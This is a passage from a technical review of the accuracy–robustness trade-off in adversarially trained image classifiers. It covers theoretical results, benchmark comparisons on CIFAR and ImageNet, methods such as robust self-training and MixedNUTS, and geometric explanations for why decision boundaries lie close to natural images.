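| 3 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Weights learned from a single example are mostly noise. The effects of that noise largely cancel out on an unaltered input, but an adversary pushes each feature against the sign of its weight, which makes them all add up. A classifier that used the true means as its weights would be almost perfectly accurate and robust. This task therefore has almost no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and finding the robust solution just takes more data.

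Schmidt and colleagues let the number of features d grow, with a mean vector of length √d and noise proportional to d^(1/4). One example is then enough to reach a standard error of 1%, while the averaging learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples to reach a robust error of 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, about the same as always giving the same answer.

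How much extra data robustness requires depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes the perturbation, so a classifier that does this first needs no more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this is why robustness was easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They suspected that the CIFAR-10 training set was too small, because their network fitted it almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

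*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes part of the loss of accuracy to networks that are too small. In its experiments, networks large enough to fit all the unaltered CIFAR-10 images still made errors on the attacked training images after 100 epochs (passes through the data). This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect fit in 2018, although the networks and the length of training differed. A larger network might reduce these errors, but it would not supply the missing examples.

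### How correct training points can raise standard error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of standard accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows that such additions can reduce standard accuracy even though their labels are correct, and even when the true function has no standard or robust error.

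Their illustration fits a curve to a staircase. From a few training points, ordinary training produces a straight line, which follows the general rise and is never far wrong. Robust training adds points just to the left and right of each original, correctly placed at the same height because each step is flat. But the learner fits a cubic spline, the curve that bends least while passing through the points, and this curve now has to level off at every training point. It fits the steps that contain training points but is badly wrong towards the ends of the staircase, where there are few data.

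A linear model with three weights shows the same effect in a few lines. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one input, (0, 0, 1), with the value 1, and chooses the shortest weight vector that fits, which is (0, 0, 1). Its average squared error is the sum of each squared weight error times how much the inputs vary in that direction. If the variances in the first two directions are 1 and 10, with no correlation, the error is

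1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The shortest vector that fits both points is (½, ½, 1), and the error becomes

1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75.

The new point halved the error in the first weight but created one in the second, where an error counts ten times as much. Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the change in error. The harm cannot occur if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training points are numerous and varied enough to determine every weight. More data should therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images.

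Their remedy is robust self-training, which earlier work had proposed as a way to improve robust accuracy. It has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images and let it label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new model adversarially on both sets, keeping its predictions on the unlabelled images close to the ordinary model's.

In the three-weight example, this means choosing, among the weights that fit both points, those whose predictions differ least from the ordinary model's on typical inputs. The unlabelled inputs vary most along the second direction, so the learner changes the second weight least. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and the error falls to about 0.09.

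For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this procedure never produces a model with higher standard error than the ordinary one, and that the model's robust error equals its standard error. The true weights satisfy all the constraints, so moving from the ordinary solution to the nearest one that satisfies them all cannot increase the distance from the true weights, where distance is measured by difference in predictions.

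Neural networks come with no such guarantee. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack, robust self-training improved both accuracies:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
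| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training alone lost 7.9 points of standard accuracy. Robust self-training lost 3.4 points, or 4.6 compared with the ordinary model that also used the unlabelled images. A good part of the original loss was therefore avoidable. The experiments do not show whether more data would remove the rest.

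### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict to the definition of robust error used in training. Training with the usual definition pushes the model to output the true class probabilities at x everywhere within the budget around x. But the true probabilities may change over that distance. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being a cat, and a version slightly altered to look more like a dog has a 60% chance. A model that outputs these probabilities is right about both images, but the usual robust error penalises it for the second answer, so minimising this error makes the model too smooth.

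Their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the model with the truth at the altered input:

SCORE is the average over x of the largest value of D(true probabilities at x′, model's probabilities at x′) among all allowed x′.

Here D measures the difference between two distributions, initially the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that predicts the true probabilities has zero SCORE and the lowest possible standard error, so the same model is optimal for both. Because of the maximum, training still focuses on the points near each example where the model is most wrong.

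Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on real images, because this requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate that and found the estimates too noisy. If D is instead a proper distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE is tied to the usual robust error R:

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering R lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but once R falls below C the lower limit starts to rise. In a one-dimensional simulation with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at roughly that point while R kept falling. Pang and colleagues link this to robust overfitting. In practice they replaced the divergence with a squared difference, and with the help of a million generated images their models ranked at or near the top of RobustBench in 2022.

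The new definition leaves much of the dispute unresolved. On the narrow stripes, the stripe-following classifier has a SCORE of zero even though the adversary can change every one of its predictions. The most accurate classifier in the Tsipras task also has a SCORE of zero, yet an attack makes it wrong almost every time. Someone who deploys a classifier still wants the label of the original input, so an adversary who moves that input into another class's region has succeeded. Pang and colleagues themselves report ordinary robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their argument is a reason to change the training loss, but standard and robust accuracy still conflict wherever the true label probabilities change sharply within the perturbation budget.

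### What a small budget costs

Two theory papers from 2026 measure the conflict under the usual definition for classifiers of unlimited flexibility. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundary with the lowest robust error to the boundary with the lowest standard error (the Bayes boundary). The robust boundary converges to the Bayes boundary as the budget ε shrinks. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore cuts this upper bound by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

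The result applies to two classes and requires inputs to occur everywhere in the space. The difference between the two class densities must also grow near the Bayes boundary at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.

In the proof, the robust classifier's region bulges a distance D past the Bayes boundary. Cutting a ball of radius r out of the bulge corrects errors at a rate proportional to D, but creates new inputs within the adversary's reach at a rate proportional to ε/r. The bulge can remain only if the second effect is at least as large as the first, so D is at most about ε/r. Near a corner, the largest ball that fits has a radius of about D, which limits D to about √ε. Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, which limits D to about ε.

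Dobriban and colleagues' example of unequal Gaussian classes fits the smooth case. A budget of 0.5 moved the best boundary by 0.69. The same formula gives a shift of 0.036 for a budget of 0.05 and 0.0035 for a budget of 0.005.

For images, the theorem is mostly of theoretical interest. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Multiplying CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions by a perturbation budget of 8/255 already gives 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the maximum norm, so the bound rules nothing out unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01. The version for finite data needs roughly ε^(−2d) examples when the boundary is smooth, which is 10^20 for ten features and a budget of 0.1.

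Morris and colleagues present their result as support for Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts with a classifier's simplicity rather than its accuracy. They describe the Tsipras bound as one for linear classifiers, but it holds for every classifier, so a more flexible classifier is still subject to it. Their theorem does not affect the bound, because the strong feature in the Tsipras task takes only two values and the perturbation budget stays at 2η or more instead of shrinking.

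Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study error rates. They measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. For any classifier, this excess lies between half and all of the sum of two quantities: its excess standard error, and the share of inputs whose prediction an allowed change can alter. (Unlike the boundary error, this share includes inputs the classifier already gets wrong.)

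The lowest excess that a learner can guarantee over a broad class of distributions also has two parts. One shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The other depends on the Euclidean budget r and remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. It is of the order

r^( β(1 + α) / (β + 1) ) when αβ is below 1.

When αβ is above 1, the loss of accuracy is of the order r, and in one borderline case it has an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent β describes how smoothly the class probability varies in its roughest direction, with smaller values allowing more abrupt changes. The exponent α limits how many inputs are ambiguous, in that the share whose class probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. With α = ½, cutting the budget by a factor of 16 reduces the loss of accuracy by a factor of 8 if β is 1, but only 4 if β is ½.

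The loss of accuracy comes from small pockets in which the more likely class switches. If a classifier keeps a pocket of width h, it has a boundary there, and inputs within r of that boundary become non-robust, which adds about r to the robust error. If it ignores the pocket, it misclassifies the pocket but adds only about h^(β+1) to the error, because the two classes are almost equally likely inside a narrow pocket. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the best robust classifier therefore ignores pockets up to about 0.1 wide, or ten times the size of the perturbation, give or take a constant factor. On stripes with certain labels, it would ignore only those about as narrow as the perturbation.

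Zhang, Peng and Yang also prove that, for a range of perturbation budgets and sufficiently rough class probabilities, no method can achieve the best convergence rate for both standard and robust error. Unrestricted classifiers therefore do face a trade-off, though it can be slight. In the paper's one-dimensional example, a method with the best standard rate has an excess robust error larger than the best achievable by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, this factor is less than 2 for a million examples. Both excess errors still tend to zero as n grows.

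### The premises in dispute

Each side can accept nearly all of the other's theorems, because the two sides start from different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues assume that the gap between classes is wider than twice the perturbation budget. The Gaussian results and both 2026 papers assume that inputs fill the space and that the classes meet. Measured distances suggest that curated image sets do have a gap, but Yang and colleagues warn that focusing on such sets may give a false sense of security, since real tasks are likely to be messier.

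Those who think the loss is avoidable also disagree about what a perturbation does. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an allowed change never alters the true label probabilities, in which case C is zero and Pang and colleagues' correction has no effect. Pang and colleagues assume that it often does alter them. If the first assumption holds for photographs at 8/255, the remaining loss comes from data and method, but if the second holds, some of the loss is inherent in the task under the usual definition of robust error. People can still recognise the altered images, which favours the first assumption, at least for pictures that were clear to begin with.

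The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable in principle for a task, but not with a particular training set. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but no algorithm can find it without enough examples.

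## How much accuracy robust models lose in practice

Robust models lose standard accuracy in practice, but how much depends heavily on which ordinary model they are compared with. Most robustness papers make no such comparison and report only the robust model's standard and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. One comparison used the most accurate ordinary model on record for the same images, which shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model. Another used an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, which comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself.

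The table gives the mean gap in standard accuracy, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its images are larger.

| Images, norm and budget | Models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to same architecture, where known | Gap to best, ten most robust models only |
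|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

More than a third of the 12-point gap on CIFAR-10 is due to differences in architecture, since it disappears when the architectures match. In every setting, the ten most robust models lose less standard accuracy than the average robust model. So across published models, greater robustness has not been associated with lower accuracy, mainly because the best models had more data and computing power.

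### Weaknesses in the comparison

Bunzel counts two robust models that are more accurate than their matched references, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. A third, also on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget, is more accurate by 0.17 points. Neither CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that a model can become robust without losing accuracy, because both references are proxies. Most models in this field are WideResNets, convolutional networks named by their depth and width. Nobody had published a standard accuracy for the large WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used that of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Of the 184 matches, 94 use proxies of this kind.

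The CIFAR-100 proxies also seem to contain an error. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy as 20.21 points below its reference. That makes the reference accuracy 95.34%, which is what WideResNet-40-8 scores on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and using that as the reference would reduce the gap to 5.6 points. The 14.0-point mean for exact matches is therefore more reliable than the 17.5-point mean, though it covers only ten models.

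Even exact matches are uncertain by about a point, because the reference accuracies come from different projects. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 96.0%, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. The leaderboard also includes four defences with a robust accuracy below 2% and a small verified network with a standard accuracy of 44.73%. Leaving out all five would only reduce the 12.0-point gap to 11.7. Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the mean is 87.5%.

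### How far the gap has closed

The Mądry model, from 2018, has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench had 93.68% and 73.71%. That model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. Attacks adapted to MeanSparse's design lower its robust accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second.

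In Bunzel's yearly figures, the mean accuracy gap between new robust models and the best ordinary model of the time also shrank, from about 15 percentage points in 2020 to 8 in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from about 30 to 14 on ImageNet.

Simpler training still gives results similar to those from 2018. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took a vision transformer (a transformer that reads an image as a series of patches) pretrained on ImageNet and adversarially trained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. It reached a standard accuracy of 85.04% and a robust accuracy of 43.60% under twenty-step PGD.

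### Generated images

Much of the progress since 2021 comes from training on images made by a generative model. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by training the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. They estimated robust accuracy with a forty-step PGD attack.

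| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

At the best mixture, the generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. The gain is probably larger than a WideResNet's would be, since vision transformers easily overfit small datasets. Even so, when this network was trained on the real images alone, most of its loss of accuracy came from having too few examples.

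Giving up more standard accuracy can add very little robustness. When Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES, raising its robustness weight β from 2 to 3 lowered standard accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy only from 71.22% to 71.31%. Raising β to 6 lowered standard accuracy to 93.07% and robust accuracy to 70.69%.

Their largest model, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. All four figures are higher than those of the models that led RobustBench in April 2026, when RobustBench did not list this model. On both datasets, its standard accuracy also exceeds that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's comparison or on RobustBench, at least if the lower of the two CIFAR-10 figures is used. Its standard accuracy is still 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary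 model on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 points below that of the best on CIFAR-100.

### What more scale would bring

Bartoldson and colleagues trained several hundred models to find out how far larger networks and datasets could take robustness. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays the same. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

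The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, up from the previous record of 70.69%.

The study forecasts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The most robust model in the study took a little over 10^21 operations, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that methods don't improve. This makes it a reasonable guide to the next few percentage points of robust accuracy, but weak evidence for a ceiling near 90%.

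In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. In their smaller test runs, using three gradient steps instead of one for the attack in the final phase of training raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered standard accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

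### Attacked images that people also misread

A ceiling near 90% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it gets wrong without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions.

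The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to what the scaling formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues judged an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had produced a picture of something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

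The three raters were a small sample, and they were hardly independent because they came from the team that built the model. They also did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 images were therefore probably unclear before the attack.

Still, the result casts doubt on Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that an allowed change never alters the true label. At 8/255, allowed changes apparently alter the true labels of several per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. The measured separation between classes does not rule this out, since it covers only unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues also found, in a preliminary check, that attacks during training can produce invalid images. Training a network to give such images their original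 labels teaches it wrong answers for pictures that look like another class, which could explain part of the loss of standard accuracy.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary model

Some of the lost accuracy can come back without further training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities from a robust network and an ordinary one:

mixed probabilities = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust, with α at least ½.

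They first round the ordinary network's output, giving its predicted class probability 1 and every other class 0. The combined prediction then always matches the robust network's if the robust network's two highest probabilities differ by more than (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.67. If the ordinary network gives "dog" probability 1 and the robust one gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.43, so the answer is "cat". If the robust network instead gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, the mixture gives "cat" 0.30 and "dog" 0.64, so the answer is "dog", as the ordinary network predicted.

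This works because robust networks are usually more confident in correct predictions, even under attack, than in wrong predictions on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues widen this difference by transforming the robust network's scores with a function that has three adjustable numbers. To choose the numbers, they attack a small set of images, save the outputs, and try 512 combinations on them. Once the outputs are saved, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

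On CIFAR-100, the leading model on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. MixedNUTS has a standard accuracy almost eight points higher, at 83.08%, and a robust accuracy less than one point lower, at 41.80%. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture by the same group, has a still higher standard accuracy of 85.21% but a robust accuracy of only 38.72%. The rounding step leaves an attack without a usable gradient, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this. RobustBench uses the lower robust accuracy measured with the adapted attack.

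MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and it gains much more standard accuracy than it loses in robust accuracy. An image that the robust network misclassifies contributes nothing to robust accuracy, so letting the ordinary network decide that image can raise standard accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is at risk only on images that the robust network classifies correctly with little confidence. Compared with the leading model on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS lowers standard error from 24.8% to 16.9% but raises boundary error from 32.6% to 41.3%. The additional correct answers are nearly all non-robust, so they mainly help users who face no adversary. MixedNUTS also has to run two networks for every image.

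### What the figures can decide

Measurements on trained models can show that a loss of accuracy was avoidable, but not that one is unavoidable. If a new model beats an older one on both standard and robust accuracy, and the attack is reliable, then the task did not make the older model's loss unavoidable. This has happened repeatedly on CIFAR-10 since 2018. MixedNUTS shows nearly the same for CIFAR-100, where most of the gap in standard accuracy between the leading robust model and an ordinary WideResNet was not necessary for the robust model's robustness. Data and training methods therefore account for a large part of the loss.

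The remaining accuracy gap is consistent with both a shortage of data and an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, as a data shortage would predict, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. But its finer classes are also closer together, which would worsen the conflict even with unlimited data.

A cleaner test would train the same architecture with and without an adversary, on the same generated images and for the same length of time. Bunzel proposes doing part of this by training ordinary versions of the large architectures that now have only proxies. The most recent comparisons may understate how much accuracy robust training loses, because the robust model was trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary one usually was not. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images help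 ordinary training too.

A ceiling on robust accuracy would not settle whether robust models must lose standard accuracy either. If attacks change what a tenth of the images show, no classifier can keep the original labels on all the altered images and also label them as people do. But a classifier could still label every unaltered test image correctly. The best CIFAR-10 models are robust on only about three quarters of the test images, and nobody has measured how much standard accuracy a model would have to lose to reach 90% robust accuracy.

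## Why decision boundaries pass close to natural inputs

Ordinary networks put their decision boundaries much closer to natural images than they need to. On CIFAR-10, the gap between classes that Yang and colleagues measured would let a boundary stay at least 0.106 away from every training image in the maximum norm. Yet perturbations of at most 0.031 in that norm can fool an ordinary network on almost every test image. Explanations disagree about how much accuracy a network would lose if its boundary moved farther away. The move should reduce accuracy if the directions in which the boundary is close help predict the label, but not if they carry no information about it.

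In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space, too improbable to appear in a test set but so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause in 2014. A linear classifier adds up its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can together produce a large change in its score.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that adding pixels increases the score of the unaltered image as well as the effect of a perturbation on that score. They trained linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Having many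 pixels is therefore not enough to bring the boundary close to the images.

### Directions in which images hardly vary

Natural images fill only a thin part of input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Researchers picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A decision boundary has to separate the classes on the manifold, but it can run in any direction away from the manifold. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to all the images, with almost no effect on how they are classified.

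They worked this out for linear classifiers. Their baseline is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, so its weights point straight from one class mean to the other. The weights of any other linear classifier deviate from this direction by some angle δ. If its boundary also passes through the midpoint between the means, then

distance from a class mean to the boundary = cos δ · (distance from that mean to the midpoint).

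How many predictions a tilt changes depends on how much the data vary in the direction of the tilt. Suppose the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the boundary, with variance 1 across the untilted boundary and variance v in the direction of the tilt. Tilting the boundary by δ then changes the predicted class for a share of inputs equal to

(1/π) · arctan(√v · tan δ).

The table uses a variance v of one millionth.

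| Tilt | Distance from a class mean, relative to no tilt | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.03% |
| 81° | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1.8% |
| 89.9° | 0.0017 | 17% |

At 81° the boundary is more than six times closer to the class means than before, but only one prediction in 500 has changed.

This shows that a boundary can tilt, but doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. In an artificial two-class task, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. The boundary tilted by about 3° when the classifier could tolerate some training errors, and by 87° when it had to fit every training image. On MNIST threes and sevens, the angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. They conjectured that deep networks overfit in a similar,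 non-linear way. If so, the right regularisation should move the boundary away from natural inputs without lowering test accuracy.

They did not know how to regularise a deep network in this way, and showed that the usual penalty on large weights can fail even for a linear classifier. After a preprocessing step that gives every direction equal variance, their MNIST classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

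Overfitting seems to be a poor explanation for the tilt in deep networks, since an ordinary network's robust accuracy stayed below 1% even when Raghunathan and colleagues gave it half a million extra images. The tilt might have another cause. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. If so, attacks on robust models should stay closer to the data manifold. The paper reports that they do, and that the effect is larger when the attack used in training is stronger.

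The dimpled manifold model attributes this closeness to how the boundary moves during training. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet that starts some way above a patch of the manifold. Training hammers the sheet down wherever an example is on the wrong side of it and leaves it alone elsewhere. The sheet soon clings to the manifold. Training then makes shallow dimples in it, so that it passes just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the manifold. This steepness also lets a tiny perturbation cross the boundary.

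On this account, adversarial training reduces accuracy because it has to deepen the dimples in the decision boundary. The boundary must then turn more sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes, and it may miss small clusters.

The model predicts that the boundary approaches the data early in training and then stays close. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from the CIFAR-10 test images to a network's boundary during training. It dropped within the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the distance was already small before training began.

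A second prediction is that the boundary is close mainly in directions that leave the manifold. To test this, the team approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Small changes to the code give the directions along the manifold. An attack restricted to these directions had to move the image several times farther to reach the boundary than an unrestricted attack did.

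However, the boundary would be farther away if an attack could use only a small set of directions. The shortest path to a flat boundary is a straight line perpendicular to it, and the projection of that line onto k random directions out of n is only about √(k/n) as long. An attack restricted to those directions therefore has to go about √(n/k) times as far. The table compares this factor, which is expected for random directions, with the measured increase.

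| Images | Directions along the manifold | Increase expected by chance | Measured increase along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet, two classes | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the boundary is farther away along the manifold than chance would predict. On MNIST it is much closer than chance, perhaps because a linear classifier can already classify those digits, as Shamir and colleagues suggest. The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only coarsely. The paper reports an average Euclidean distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while an unrestricted attack needed to move an image only about 0.3.

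In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided having to estimate the manifold by adding directions in which the data do not vary. They inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into every CIFAR-10 image, then trained a network on the enlarged images. Its standard accuracy was 95.63%, compared with 90.47% for the same architecture on the original images. Its robust accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, which could also change the inserted pixels. When the researchers reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy rose to 86.25%. They concluded that the network had gained accuracy by forming steep boundaries along the added directions.

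The recovery shows that the attack relied mostly on the inserted pixels, but not that the network resists changes to the original ones. The attacker didn't know about the reset, and an informed attacker would have perturbed only the original pixels. Even an uninformed ten-step attack called BIM reduced accuracy after the reset to 60.02%. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a diagnostic tool, not a secure defence. The experiment also cannot show that the added pixels made the network less robust, because the ordinary network's robust accuracy was already only 0.01%.

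### Directions that help to predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues hold that the boundary is close because an adversary can reverse features that really do predict the label. Their main evidence is an experiment in which every training label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Use it to perturb each training image slightly, until the network assigns the image to some other class.
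3. Label the perturbed image with that other class, so that a picture of a cat may now have the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

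In the random version, the network could have learned from visible, robust features, because the attack may slightly alter those too. A second version rules this out by always moving a given class to the same target. If every perturbed cat is labeled "dog", a network that learned the visible features would classify ordinary cats as dogs, and its test accuracy would be close to zero. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the correct class in new images. This is evidence against the idea that the boundary is close only because of overfitting, since a pattern peculiar to the first network's training sample would not help classify test images.

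Shamir and colleagues have a geometric explanation for the same result. Suppose the first network's boundary passes one unit below every cat and one unit above every dog. The attack moves each cat down two units and each dog up two, and the labels are then swapped. The new network has to put the lowered cats, now labelled "dog", on the dog side of its boundary. If it again leaves one unit of room, its boundary passes one unit above the lowered cats, which is one unit below the original ones. This is the same place as the first network's boundary, so the new network recognises ordinary cats.

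This explanation of why the new network can work needs no separate notion of a feature. The team says its account need not contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues, and suggests that directions off the manifold correspond to non-robust features. But the two accounts lead to different predictions about directions that carry no information about the label. If closeness comes from useful features, the boundary should be far away in those directions, whereas under the dimpled manifold model it should be closest there.

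Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, began by testing this on artificial data with 100 directions. One direction determined the label, and the other 99 contained only noise. The trained network had mostly learned to ignore the noise. The median distance to its boundary was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the search could use any combination of the other 99.

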